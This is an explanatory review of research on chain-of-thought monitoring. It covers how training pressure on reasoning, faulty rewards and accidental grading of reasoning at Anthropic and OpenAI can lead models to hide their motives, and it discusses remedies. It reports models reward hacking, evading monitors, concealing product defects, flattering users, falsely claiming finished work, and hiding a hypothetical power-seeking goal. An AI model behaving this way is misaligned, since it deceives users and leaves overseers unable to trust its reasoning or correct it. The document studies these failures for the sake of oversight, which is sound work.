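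A more accurate reward for answers would help. If a fact-checker replaced the customers' ratings, honest answers would get the highest reward, and the model would gain nothing by hiding a motive. But a developer who could grade answers that well would hardly need to penalize the reasoning. Developers are most tempted to use the penalty when the reward on outputs is flawed, which is also when it is most likely to teach the model to hide its motives.

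### Whether the two rewards agree

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the reasoning and a part that depends on the output. On their account, training makes the reasoning harder to monitor when the two parts conflict, but not when they are aligned or orthogonal (independent of each other).

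The rewards are aligned if reasoning that scores well also helps produce outputs that score well. Suppose one grader checks the shop assistant's answers against the medical evidence, and another rewards reasoning that recalls what the trials found. A model that recalls the trials is more likely to answer correctly, so both rewards encourage the same reasoning, and that reasoning stays informative about the answer.

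The two rewards are orthogonal if the developer rewards British spelling in the chain of thought, because the customers' ratings don't depend on how the model spells its reasoning. The assistant may still flatter people to get better ratings, but a monitor can find its plan to do so as easily as before.

In the earlier example, the ratings reward flattery, but the monitor penalizes the reasoning that naturally leads to it. The model can score well on both only if its reasoning stops showing why it answers as it does.

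This account has the practical advantage that a developer can apply it before training, although the classification isn't always obvious. A small charge for long reasoning looks as harmless as a spelling rule. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used such a charge to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to answer science questions with less reasoning. A judge model rated the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The average on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. It also fell on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which were not part of the training. The losses are modest, but the reward contained no monitor and no objection to anything the model might say. It only made words expensive, and the model dropped some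 that a reader would have needed. (The researchers later recovered part of the loss by rewarding reasoning for being informative.)

People also disagree about training that seems clearly aligned. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains models on examples of reasoning that works through its written safety rules and reaches an answer that follows them, so the reasoning and the answer agree. Yet *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists the method among the things that might cause a model to obfuscate its reasoning, because it selects for the content of that reasoning. It is easy to check whether the rewards for reasoning and for answers agree on the training examples, but harder to know whether they will still agree when the same model later trains on thousands of tasks whose graders have undiscovered flaws.

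### Losing information without grading the reasoning

The obvious precaution is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several leading AI companies and institutes, explain why this helps and why it may not be enough.

They give two reasons why reasoning is informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers allow has to pass through the written text. The model must therefore use its chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks, and its early training on human writing makes it likely to use the words in their ordinary sense. The second reason is propensity, a tendency to think aloud even when the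 task doesn't require it. Flattering a customer takes no planning, so a monitor of the shop assistant depends on propensity, which training can change more easily.

A chain of thought can be informative even if no one trained it to be honest. When only the answer earns reward, the reasoning can contain whatever helps, including things the developer would have punished in an answer. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile because it depends on how companies currently train models. They describe four ways developers could lose it. Developers might train the reasoning directly, for example to be short or inoffensive. Much more reinforcement learning might cause it to drift from readable language, since correct answers don't require readable reasoning. New architectures might carry out long calculations in activations, without text. Finally, training pressure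 on other parts of the model might affect the reasoning indirectly.

This indirect effect is spillover, the subject of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) by Drori, Marks and colleagues. It can arise because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a grader marks down any answer in which the shop assistant mentions a customer's money troubles. Training adjusts the parameters to make such sentences less likely in the answer, and the same adjustment may stop the model from mentioning money in its reasoning, even if the customer's savings still affect what it tells her.

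OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the company's research on the subject, describes another mechanism. A model's answer follows from its reasoning, so if reasoning that openly weighs a bad option tends to come before answers that score badly, training makes such reasoning rarer. Often this is just how a model learns to reason well. It becomes a problem when the grader catches only some bad answers. Candid reasoning may lead to clumsy bad answers that the grader catches, and vague reasoning to plausible ones that it misses.

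People can also pass this pressure from one model to the next. If human raters see the chain of thought, it may influence their judgment of the answer, and a reward model trained on their ratings will pass on that influence even though it never reads the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add a case that is harder to avoid, in which a developer uses a CoT monitor to find and repair training tasks that models can cheat on. The repairs are sensible, but tasks on which models cheat without writing about it stay in the training set, so over many runs the repairs favor models that leave cheating out of their chain of thought.

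These mechanisms explain how spillover could happen, but not how much occurs in commercial training. Guan and colleagues say only that pressure on answers has sometimes spilled over into reasoning.

### Rewards that differ from the task

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied an even more ordinary problem, a reward that favors something other than what the prompt asks for. They did not reward any content in the reasoning or use a monitor in training. They built three tasks, each with a true reward that matched the instructions and a misspecified reward that did not.

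In the length task, the model had to follow an instruction within a word limit, which ranged from 909 to 1,472 depending on the model. It received the true reward for staying within the limit and the misspecified reward for exceeding it. In the judging task, the model divided one point between two responses that human raters had liked equally, one labeled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the misspecified reward was highest for giving Gemini 0.9. In the coding task, the model wrote solutions to programming problems with ten tests each. It received the true reward for passing all ten and the misspecified reward for passing at least one but not all, which imitates a faulty set of tests.

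On each task, the researchers trained two versions of three open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano), a control on the true reward and another on the misspecified one. They repeated everything three times with different random seeds. Both versions got the same prompts, so they differed only in their training. In many other tests, an experimenter plants a hint in the prompt, and a monitor can do well just by spotting the hint when the reasoning repeats it.

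An answer counted as reward hacking when it scored higher on the misspecified reward than on the true one. The control models reward hacked in 5 percent of cases on average, and the other models in 87 percent. A monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the reasoning but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18 percent of the reward-hacking answers.

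Yan and Hewitt score this with two versions of g-mean² (the product of the two accuracy rates). The first measures how well the monitor recognizes actual hacks, with a correction for those the control model would have produced anyway. The second measures how well it can tell from the reasoning which reward the model was trained on. The averages were 0.13 and 0.17, respectively, while flagging half the cases at random would score 0.25 on the second version. The scores were low because the monitor seldom flagged anything, not because it confused the two kinds of model.

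The scores stayed low while hacking increased, rather than falling from a high starting point as the title's mention of degradation suggests. They could hardly have started high, because the two models in a pair are identical before training, so a monitor has no difference to find. If it flags a share p of the reasoning from both, the second score is p × (1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to hack without ever developing reasoning that reveals it, but it doesn't show that their reasoning became less candid.

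In the length task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit but wrote up to three times the permitted amount, as the reward had taught them to do. This resembles surface compliance more closely than most results on reward hacking do, because the stated aim and the conduct differ within a single reply. In the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left nothing for the monitor to check. When the reasoning still contained a draft of the program, the monitor could often find the fault in it.

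This doesn't necessarily mean the models were hiding anything. The researchers gave the original models reasoning from the models that had learned to exceed the word limit, and the original models then exceeded it too in 85 to 93 percent of cases. The reasoning led to long answers mainly by listing so many topics that a short answer became impossible, but it never mentioned length. GPT-5.6 Luna detected some of these long lists that a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, missed. The stronger monitor did no better on the judging task, because the reasoning rarely discussed the names of the two companies' models.

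The result evidently does not require an open contradiction between prompt and reward, though this was tested on only one task with three models. No real developer would ask for brevity and reward length, so Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and trained the models again. The score for recognizing hacks averaged 0.19, compared with 0.21 when the prompt stated the limit. It rose for gpt-oss-120b and fell for the other two models.

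### Describing the reward to the model

The same paper tests a remedy called reward description training, which doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward. The developer first trains a model as usual, saving sample answers and their rewards during training. Another language model reads the answers to the five prompts where rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favors. The developer keeps the description that, when added to the prompt, most increases an untrained model's reward.

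Training then restarts from the original model. Half of the samples come from prompts that include the description, which the model usually mentions in its reasoning. The developer trains the model on these samples as if the prompts had not included the description, so the model learns to state what the reward favors when it sees an ordinary prompt.

The table gives averages over the three models.

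| Task | Hack rate, ordinary training | Hack rate, description training | Recognizing hacks, before and after | Recognizing the reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The overall gain was 24 points on the first score and 42 on the second. The monitor's detection rate for hacking rose from 0.18 to 0.85. The two scores differ most on coding because a program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack, even if the model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that the program should contain a bug. A monitor that flags such reasoning correctly identifies the model's aim, but the flag is a false alarm under the first score.

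The monitor also raised false alarms on the judging task. Control models there were trained with a description of the true reward as favoring an even split whatever the quality of the responses. They repeated this description in their reasoning, and the monitor flagged it as suspicious even though the models were doing what the experimenters intended. On the length task, gpt-oss-120b largely failed to learn the hack the second time. Its hack rate was 0.45, down from 1.00, and its scores did not improve.

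For coding, there is also some evidence that the new reasoning was connected to what the models did, and wasn't just a sentence they had learned to recite. When the researchers gave the original models the new reasoning, those models produced hacks 28 points more often than with the old reasoning. On the length task, the old reasoning had already led to long answers, and the new reasoning only made the cause easier to read. If this training worked on the shop assistant, it would produce reasoning such as "customers rate me higher when I say it works". The assistant would still say it works, but the developer could use a monitor to find out why.

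### What more reinforcement learning does

If faulty rewards and spillover are common, one might expect monitorability to decline steadily as companies do more reinforcement learning. OpenAI has looked for such a decline with 13 evaluations. Some plant an influence in the prompt. Others use mathematics and physics problems that can only be solved with one of a few known theorems, and check whether the monitor can find such a theorem in the reasoning behind a correct answer. A third group uses outcomes that reveal misbehavior by themselves. For example, if the tests pass on an impossible coding task, the model must have tampered with something.

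Guan and colleagues applied the collection to versions of two 2025 models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, saved at different points in their reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose considerably early in training and then stayed roughly level, except for a noticeable dip midway through Codex Max's training. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. In the o3 run, scores fell on two tests that plant hints in exam questions, probably because the model had come to think less about those questions.

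OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at the scale of those runs doesn't materially reduce monitorability, but cautions that there are only two runs and that much larger ones might reduce it. The result is evidence against the idea that monitorability must decline. However, an average over many evaluations can hide a loss on one kind of behavior. OpenAI also used its own models as the monitors, which may have made its models appear easier to read than those of other companies.

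Smaller experiments show a similar early rise, but later results were mixed. Xiong and colleagues averaged the results of two small models over tests in science, code and general knowledge. Over the first 300 training steps, g-mean² peaked at 0.06 to 0.17 above its starting value, depending on the training data. Over the next 500, it rose another 0.09 for models trained on a mixture of all subjects, stayed level for those trained on science, and fell by 0.04 for those trained on mathematics. Better task performance didn't reliably come with better monitorability. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model settling on a narrower range of answers and attending more closely to the prompt, rather than to its answers depending more on the reasoning. If they are right, a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that the text has become a fuller account of how the model decides.

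For value integration, the differences in monitorability between behaviors matter more than the average. In nearly every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. But OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a test of flattery, in which the model judges who was wrong in a real-life dispute and may side with the user. In another test, the model's tools are broken and it sometimes claims to have finished the job. Some of these false claims also left no trace in the reasoning. Both cases resemble that of the shopkeeper.

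### Tracing a loss to its cause

If a developer adds a monitor penalty to the reward and monitorability has fallen a month later, the penalty is an obvious possible cause. But the same run may also have had a tighter limit on the length of reasoning, new tasks with faulty graders, or stronger pressure on the style of answers, any of which could lower the score. The score may also have fallen because the model misbehaved less, as with sandbagging in OpenAI's tests.

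A model's reasoning doesn't conclusively show whether training penalized what it wrote there. Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded one model, about the size of o4-mini, for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mainly because the reasoning became very short. A simple length penalty would also shorten reasoning, though in this run monitorability kept falling after the length had stabilized. They penalized a second model for mentioning three particular topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations got worse, possibly because those topics seldom came up in the training data. That is mildly reassuring about small accidental penalties, but a developer with only three or four evaluations could easily have missed the change.

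Measured monitorability also depends on how the test is run. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven existing models without further training. They gave the models small nudges, such as a passing remark that an airline had been criticized for its labor practices, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the nudge had changed the model's choice. In a matched version, the user told the model to act on the nudge and conceal it. Monitors caught 60 to 94 percent of the changes under this explicit instruction, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning. In two of the four kinds of task, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower when the nudge was only a passing remark. On everyday choices between two options, system prompts like those a developer might write to keep a model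 on topic cut detection of the casual nudges from 16 percent to 5 percent, while the nudges kept changing the answers. Measuring monitorability before and after adding such a prompt would therefore show a serious loss even though the model was the same.

Model size and the amount of reasoning allowed are also confounders. Guan and colleagues find that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more compute. They call this extra compute a "monitorability tax". A company that moves to a larger model with short reasoning may lose monitorability from that change alone.

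The cleanest way to isolate the penalty's effect is to train a second model the same way but without the penalty, much as Yan and Hewitt trained their pairs. Suppose the score falls from 0.70 to 0.50 with the penalty and from 0.70 to 0.60 without it. The penalty then accounts for about half of the loss. But one pair may not be enough, because results can vary between runs. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, gpt-oss-20b's score for recognizing hacks averaged 0.27 with a spread of 0.27 over three runs, since the reasoning collapsed in some runs and not in others. A difference of 0.10 between two single runs would mean little with that much variation, and few companies will repeat a large training run several times.

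Even with a clear answer, a developer would still have to decide whether to keep the penalty. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results and consider returning to an earlier checkpoint if the scores fall. They also acknowledge that training on the reasoning might improve a model's alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. To judge whether it had, a developer would need evidence from something other than the chain of thought it had just trained.

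## Accidental use of reasoning in reward

Developers can also train on a model's reasoning by accident. During reinforcement learning, software collects each episode (one complete attempt at a task) and passes it to whatever computes the reward. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning out of the reward has to remove it first. If the software for some tasks skips this removal, a grader that should judge only the shop assistant's reply also reads in the reasoning that the assistant expected the truth to upset the customer, and may give the reply a lower score as a result.

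Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they accidentally used models' reasoning in reward. Their follow-up tests measured monitorability, the scores that graders gave, and how well a model can keep a secret, but not the models' values.

### Anthropic's disclosures

The earliest known case is Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, attributes it to miscommunication in its post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic apparently had no clear position on whether avoiding training against the chain of thought was a priority. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, with clarifying the matter. Anthropic had asked METR to review its pilot risk report on Opus 4 as a trial of outside accountability (Anthropic, 2025).

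In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Opus 4.5, its published report on the model's tests, to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. The next Opus model, 4.6, had two separate errors. One exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of training samples. These samples came near the end of training, and Redwood thinks they could still have affected the model's behavior.

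The other error was far larger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the code computing the reward could see the reasoning in about 8 percent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8 percent figure only for Mythos Preview, though people often quote it for all three models. According to a reader's comment on Redwood's post, the error affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

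Exposing a model's reasoning to the grader doesn't always change the reward. A program that only checks a spreadsheet's total will ignore everything else it receives, so one reader argued that the error probably had no effect. But Anthropic says that in some cases the reward came from preference models, which are trained to score answers as people would. A preference model could well penalize a stated intention to cheat, even if its developer only wanted it to judge the finished work.

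Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, and its tests were inconclusive. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic interprets this as a modest but notable gain in the model's ability to control what its reasoning reveals. The error may have contributed, but Opus 4.6 did not show the gain despite training with the same error, and Mythos Preview's much greater capability could also explain it.

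A second test replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance didn't suffer. The model was therefore not hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The test can't detect what the model left out of its reasoning, and a grader that penalizes certain remarks is more likely to cause omissions than hidden information.

Opus 4.8 is a rough comparison, since far less of its training exposed its reasoning. According to the same reader, it did about as well as Opus 4.7 at secret side tasks and on monitorability evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 calls the model's written reasoning a good reflection of its later behavior. These findings are only weak evidence that the exposure had little effect, because the two models also differ in other ways.

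The error had little effect on Anthropic's overall risk assessment, partly because the company had never relied much on the chain of thought. It has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning fully and accurately shows how the model thinks. The company concluded that its mistakes in developing Mythos Preview, including this one, posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models.

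### OpenAI's two lines of evidence

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that language models used as graders had seen the reasoning of some of its released models during part of their reinforcement learning. Redwood Research staff read an early draft of the disclosure and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, and gave two main reasons.

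First, access to the reasoning barely changed the graders' scores. OpenAI compared a grader that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and their scores agreed about as often as those of two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions. This rules out a grader that routinely rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning, but not a small or rare effect. In Redwood's hypothetical example, two blind graders disagree 3 percent of the time because their instructions differ. If access to the reasoning changed another 1 percent of the scores, the comparison would probably not reveal it.

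Redwood thinks a more informative figure would be the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. This would measure how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

OpenAI's other reason is that monitorability, measured with the evaluations of Guan and colleagues, stayed fairly level through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so other parts of that model's training could have hidden a drop in monitorability.

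The evaluations also cover only certain behaviors, and most showed no loss even when Guan and colleagues deliberately penalized a model for mentioning certain topics. The score can show a general loss of candor, but a model could stop making one rare kind of statement without visibly changing the score.

### A scenario the evidence leaves open

Redwood Research describes a case in which both of OpenAI's results are correct and the training has still removed something important. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had developed a goal of gaining power, and mentioned it in 0.1 percent of the episodes that the affected grader scored. The grader lowered the reward in those episodes and ignored the reasoning in all others. Since it scored 1.5 percent of all episodes, the share with a lowered reward would be

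0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high and would be correct for a rate of 1 percent.)

During training, the model learns to leave the goal out of its reasoning but still has the goal. OpenAI's comparison of graders would miss this, because the grader changes its score in only one of every thousand episodes. The monitorability score would miss it too, because the rest of the reasoning is as informative as before.

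Whether such a small share could teach the model anything depends on the size of the run. In a hypothetical run of 10 million episodes, the affected grader would score 150,000 episodes and lower the reward in 150 of them. A run ten times as long would have 1,500 such cases. OpenAI treats the real size as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or word fragments). At the rates in the example, about 150 million of those would be affected. Redwood's own estimate is an upper bound of 1.5 billion, because it assumes that the grader lowered the reward in 1 percent of the episodes it scored.

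On that basis, Redwood argues that even this small share could amount to more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than in almost any published experiment on damage to monitorability. The comparison relies on the mistaken figure, so the correction makes the argument less convincing, though not necessarily wrong.

It also assumes that weak pressure adds up. Suppose the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in rewards, measured in standard deviations. Redwood estimates that a million such episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which it accounts for all the variation. Theory predicts this for the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms when each training step is small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but expects the companies' own training teams to know much more.

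OpenAI's best answer comes from separate experiments, in which various amounts of training with pressure on the reasoning did not change several of the reasoning's properties. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model did. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might stop admitting to a bad goal much sooner, or much later, than it changes its tone. Redwood would like OpenAI to run the same experiments on rare admissions of this kind.

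OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons, which may well be good. If a company had monitors read 100,000 of the affected episodes, it would expect about 100 mentions of the goal at the assumed rate and would probably notice them. A milder remark, such as a hint at such a goal, would be easier to miss.

Redwood concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 percent of the concern it would otherwise have about deploying the affected models. It puts the chance that training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying things at roughly 3 percent, with a question mark after the number. Both figures are one reviewer's judgments, not calculations, and they depend on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had reported its evidence selectively.

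Even in the bad scenario, Redwood expects that a monitor would usually still catch harmful actions, because the model's reasoning would probably reveal them. But developers would lose the earlier evidence that the model had a bad goal. That loss is limited for a company that mainly wants to stop harmful acts, but more serious for one that wants to measure value integration, because a stray remark about a goal the model doesn't admit to elsewhere is some of the best evidence that its stated values don't guide it.

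### Other ways to the same loss

Redwood thinks two other mechanisms may well have affected monitorability more than the accidental grading did. One is spillover, in which rewards on final answers also change the reasoning. The other is that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning. Redwood therefore warns company staff and outside campaigners against focusing too much on keeping reasoning out of the reward.

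Anthropic describes the same inheritance in Mythos Preview. Early in training, the model learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters with access to the reasoning also selected some of the transcripts. Fixing the reward code would not remove the effects of those incentives or filters.

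Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text resembling its private reasoning in replies to users, which graders are meant to judge. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this habit matters more than the technical errors. In an appendix to Redwood's post on Anthropic, he guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to training that in effect optimizes the chain of thought, but not mainly to the accidental exposure.

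### Finding exposed reasoning

OpenAI built a system to automatically detect training on the chain of thought, and also ran it on past training runs. By the time the system found OpenAI's errors, the affected models had been released. Anthropic's larger error persisted through at least three models. Redwood speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking every task.

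Redwood suggests having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives, which would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 1 in 4,000. However, the person reading must know that exposed reasoning is a fault, and there may be no representative sample before the first model trains. For the smaller error in Opus 4.6, reading 100 examples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it. A 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 examples, so software would have to do the checking.

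Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a random episode and checks whether the reward changes. This works well for a grader that often responds to the reasoning, but it could miss one that penalizes only rare remarks, unless the tester inserts such remarks. Checking whether the reasoning appears in the grader's input avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the grader responds. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work.

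Outsiders have little chance of finding such errors on their own. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood's post on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, partly because the models often wrote openly about misbehaving. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR had access to the unredacted text and criticized the strength of the report's reasoning in several places. The larger exposure, which also affected Opus 4.6, became public about four weeks later.

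Reviewers can still improve what a company tells the public. Redwood at first struggled to evaluate OpenAI's main claims because the draft left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. A reviewer would need access to the reward code's inputs, as well as the company's report, to find an exposure that the company had missed.

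## Rewarding a chain of thought for being informative

A developer can reward a model's reasoning for being informative about what the model then does, good or bad, so that hiding a plan would lower the model's reward. Penalizing bad thoughts, by contrast, teaches the model to leave them out of its reasoning. Researchers have tried rewarding informative reasoning on reward hacking, denial of product defects, replies to harmful requests, and influences planted in the prompt. None of their experiments measured a model's values in general.

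### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the shop assistant, when asked whether the supplement works, says yes half the time and no the other half. Someone who sees only the question can only guess the answer. If the reasoning always makes clear which answer is coming, reading it removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between reasoning and answer is one bit, or 0.69 nats. If the reasoning reads the same before both answers, the mutual information is zero.

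*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a term to the reward that measures how much the chain of thought helps a reader predict the output, beyond what the prompt already allows. The term is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where O is the output, Z the chain of thought and X the prompt.

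The training algorithm samples 16 replies to each prompt anyway, which makes the quantity cheap to estimate. For each reply, the developer computes how probable the output is after the model's own reasoning, and how probable the same output would have been after each of the 16 chains of thought:

reward = ln P(output | prompt, own reasoning) − ln (average of P(output | prompt, reasoning) over all 16).

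If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.5 on average, the reward is ln 1.8, or about 0.59. If all 16 chains make the answer equally likely, the reward is zero. The researchers then divide the reward by the output's length, rescale the result and cap it. The calculation needs no monitor or labels, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which misbehavior to look for.

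### When more information helps a monitor

A monitor rarely needs to predict the whole output. It looks for some property Y, such as whether the reply contains a false claim. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first term on the right is the information the reasoning gives about the property, and the second is the information it gives about the rest of the output. Neither can be negative, so the total is an upper bound on the information about any particular property. But raising the total may raise only the second term, which the monitor doesn't need. Suppose each of the assistant's replies is either true or false and either short or long, with all four combinations equally likely. Reasoning that reveals only the length carries one bit of information about the output but none about whether it is true.

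A related result limits how much more accurately a monitor can detect a property Y by reading the reasoning Z. The best monitor that reads it can exceed the accuracy of the best one that sees only the prompt X by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)). A gain of 40 percentage points therefore requires the reasoning to provide at least 0.08 nats of information about the property beyond what the prompt provides, though that much information doesn't guarantee the gain.

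To conclude that a higher total means better monitoring, Anwar and colleagues assume that training adds information to the reasoning without removing any. An ideal monitor then does at least as well on every property, since it can ignore the added information, and does better on at least one yes-or-no property. That property may not be the one the developer cares about. Real monitors can also be distracted by extra text, and reinforcement learning rewrites reasoning instead of appending to it. The researchers call the assumption reasonable but concede that training may violate it.

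### Less reward hacking

They tested the reward on small Qwen models in three settings that invited reward hacking. In programming, the model saw two of the three tests its code should pass, and earlier training had shown it solutions that passed only those two. In mathematics, the grader also accepted any negative number, and the prompt hinted at this. In the third setting, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and the grader checked only that the result compiled. The table gives the final percentages for the 7-billion-parameter models.

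| Reward | Programming: hacking / monitor accuracy | Mathematics: hacking / monitor accuracy | Lean: hacking / monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96 / 92 | 99 / 32 | 85 / 16 |
| Task and monitor penalty | 72 / 28 | 97 / 6 | 98 / 1 |
| Task, monitor penalty and information | 12 / 89 | 1 / 94 | 26 / 51 |
| Task, monitor penalty and labels | 5 / 94 | 1 / 94 | 6 / 81 |

The last row shows, for comparison, the results when the model also earned reward whenever the monitor's verdict was correct, which requires labels. The information reward came close to those results in programming and mathematics without labels. But the model trained with it got 19 percent of the mathematics answers correct, against 24 percent for a model trained with an accurate grader.

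The monitor accuracies are less impressive than they look, because when only 12 percent of programs are hacks, a monitor that never flags anything is right 88 percent of the time. Such a monitor would score about 99 percent in mathematics and 74 percent in Lean, well above the real monitor in both. So the table shows mainly that the information reward stopped the model from hacking, probably because a genuine solution with a genuine explanation earns all the rewards at once. This removes the conflict between the rewards for reasoning and for output. A judge model's ratings of the reasoning's completeness, or coverage, on a scale from 0 to 4 are better evidence about the reasoning itself. Compared with the monitor penalty alone, the information reward raised coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean, but hardly changed it in mathematics.

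### Repairing degraded reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by some of the same researchers, separates the two effects better. Anwar and colleagues began with three models whose reasoning had already become less informative. The first was gpt-oss-120b after the length penalty had shortened its reasoning. The second was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. The third was gpt-oss-120b after training on invented documents about a customer-support assistant. These documents taught the model to conceal product defects and stated that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but contained no examples of disguised reasoning.

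The repair used the information reward alone, without any task reward, label or monitor. It had two further features:

- The least informative reasoning got the most attention. Within each group of replies, the researchers capped the reward at the 75th percentile, so that a model gained nothing by improving chains of thought that were already among the best.
- A limit kept the output that follows a given chain of thought close to what the degraded model would have produced from it. This makes it costly to give old words a new, private meaning. The limit doesn't restrict which reasoning the model writes, so its behavior can still change.

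The information reward updated the model only through the words of the reasoning, and the limit only through the words of the output.

For the compressed model, the best-documented run on hard science questions recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability rating and kept 80 percent of the savings in length. The average rating rose from 3.48 to about 3.66, compared with 3.79 for the original model. The same run recovered 42 percent of the loss on general-knowledge questions and 24 percent on competition mathematics, neither of which was part of the training. The paper's summary says that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but this run recovered more than half only on the science questions.

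The other two models changed more. All the figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Degraded | Repaired, no limit | Repaired, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: answers that are hacks | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
| Programming: correct answers | 11.2 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| Programming: hacks the monitor flags | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| Programming: false alarms | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Support: replies that deny a defect | 55.6 | 0.0 | 24.5 |
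| Support: denials the monitor flags | 39.5 | none left | 93.1 |

With the limit in place, undetected hacks fell from about 85 in every 100 programming answers to about 17. Most of the drop came from the model hacking less, since the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining hacks. The support model denied defects less than half as often as before, and nearly all the remaining denials were now visible in its reasoning.

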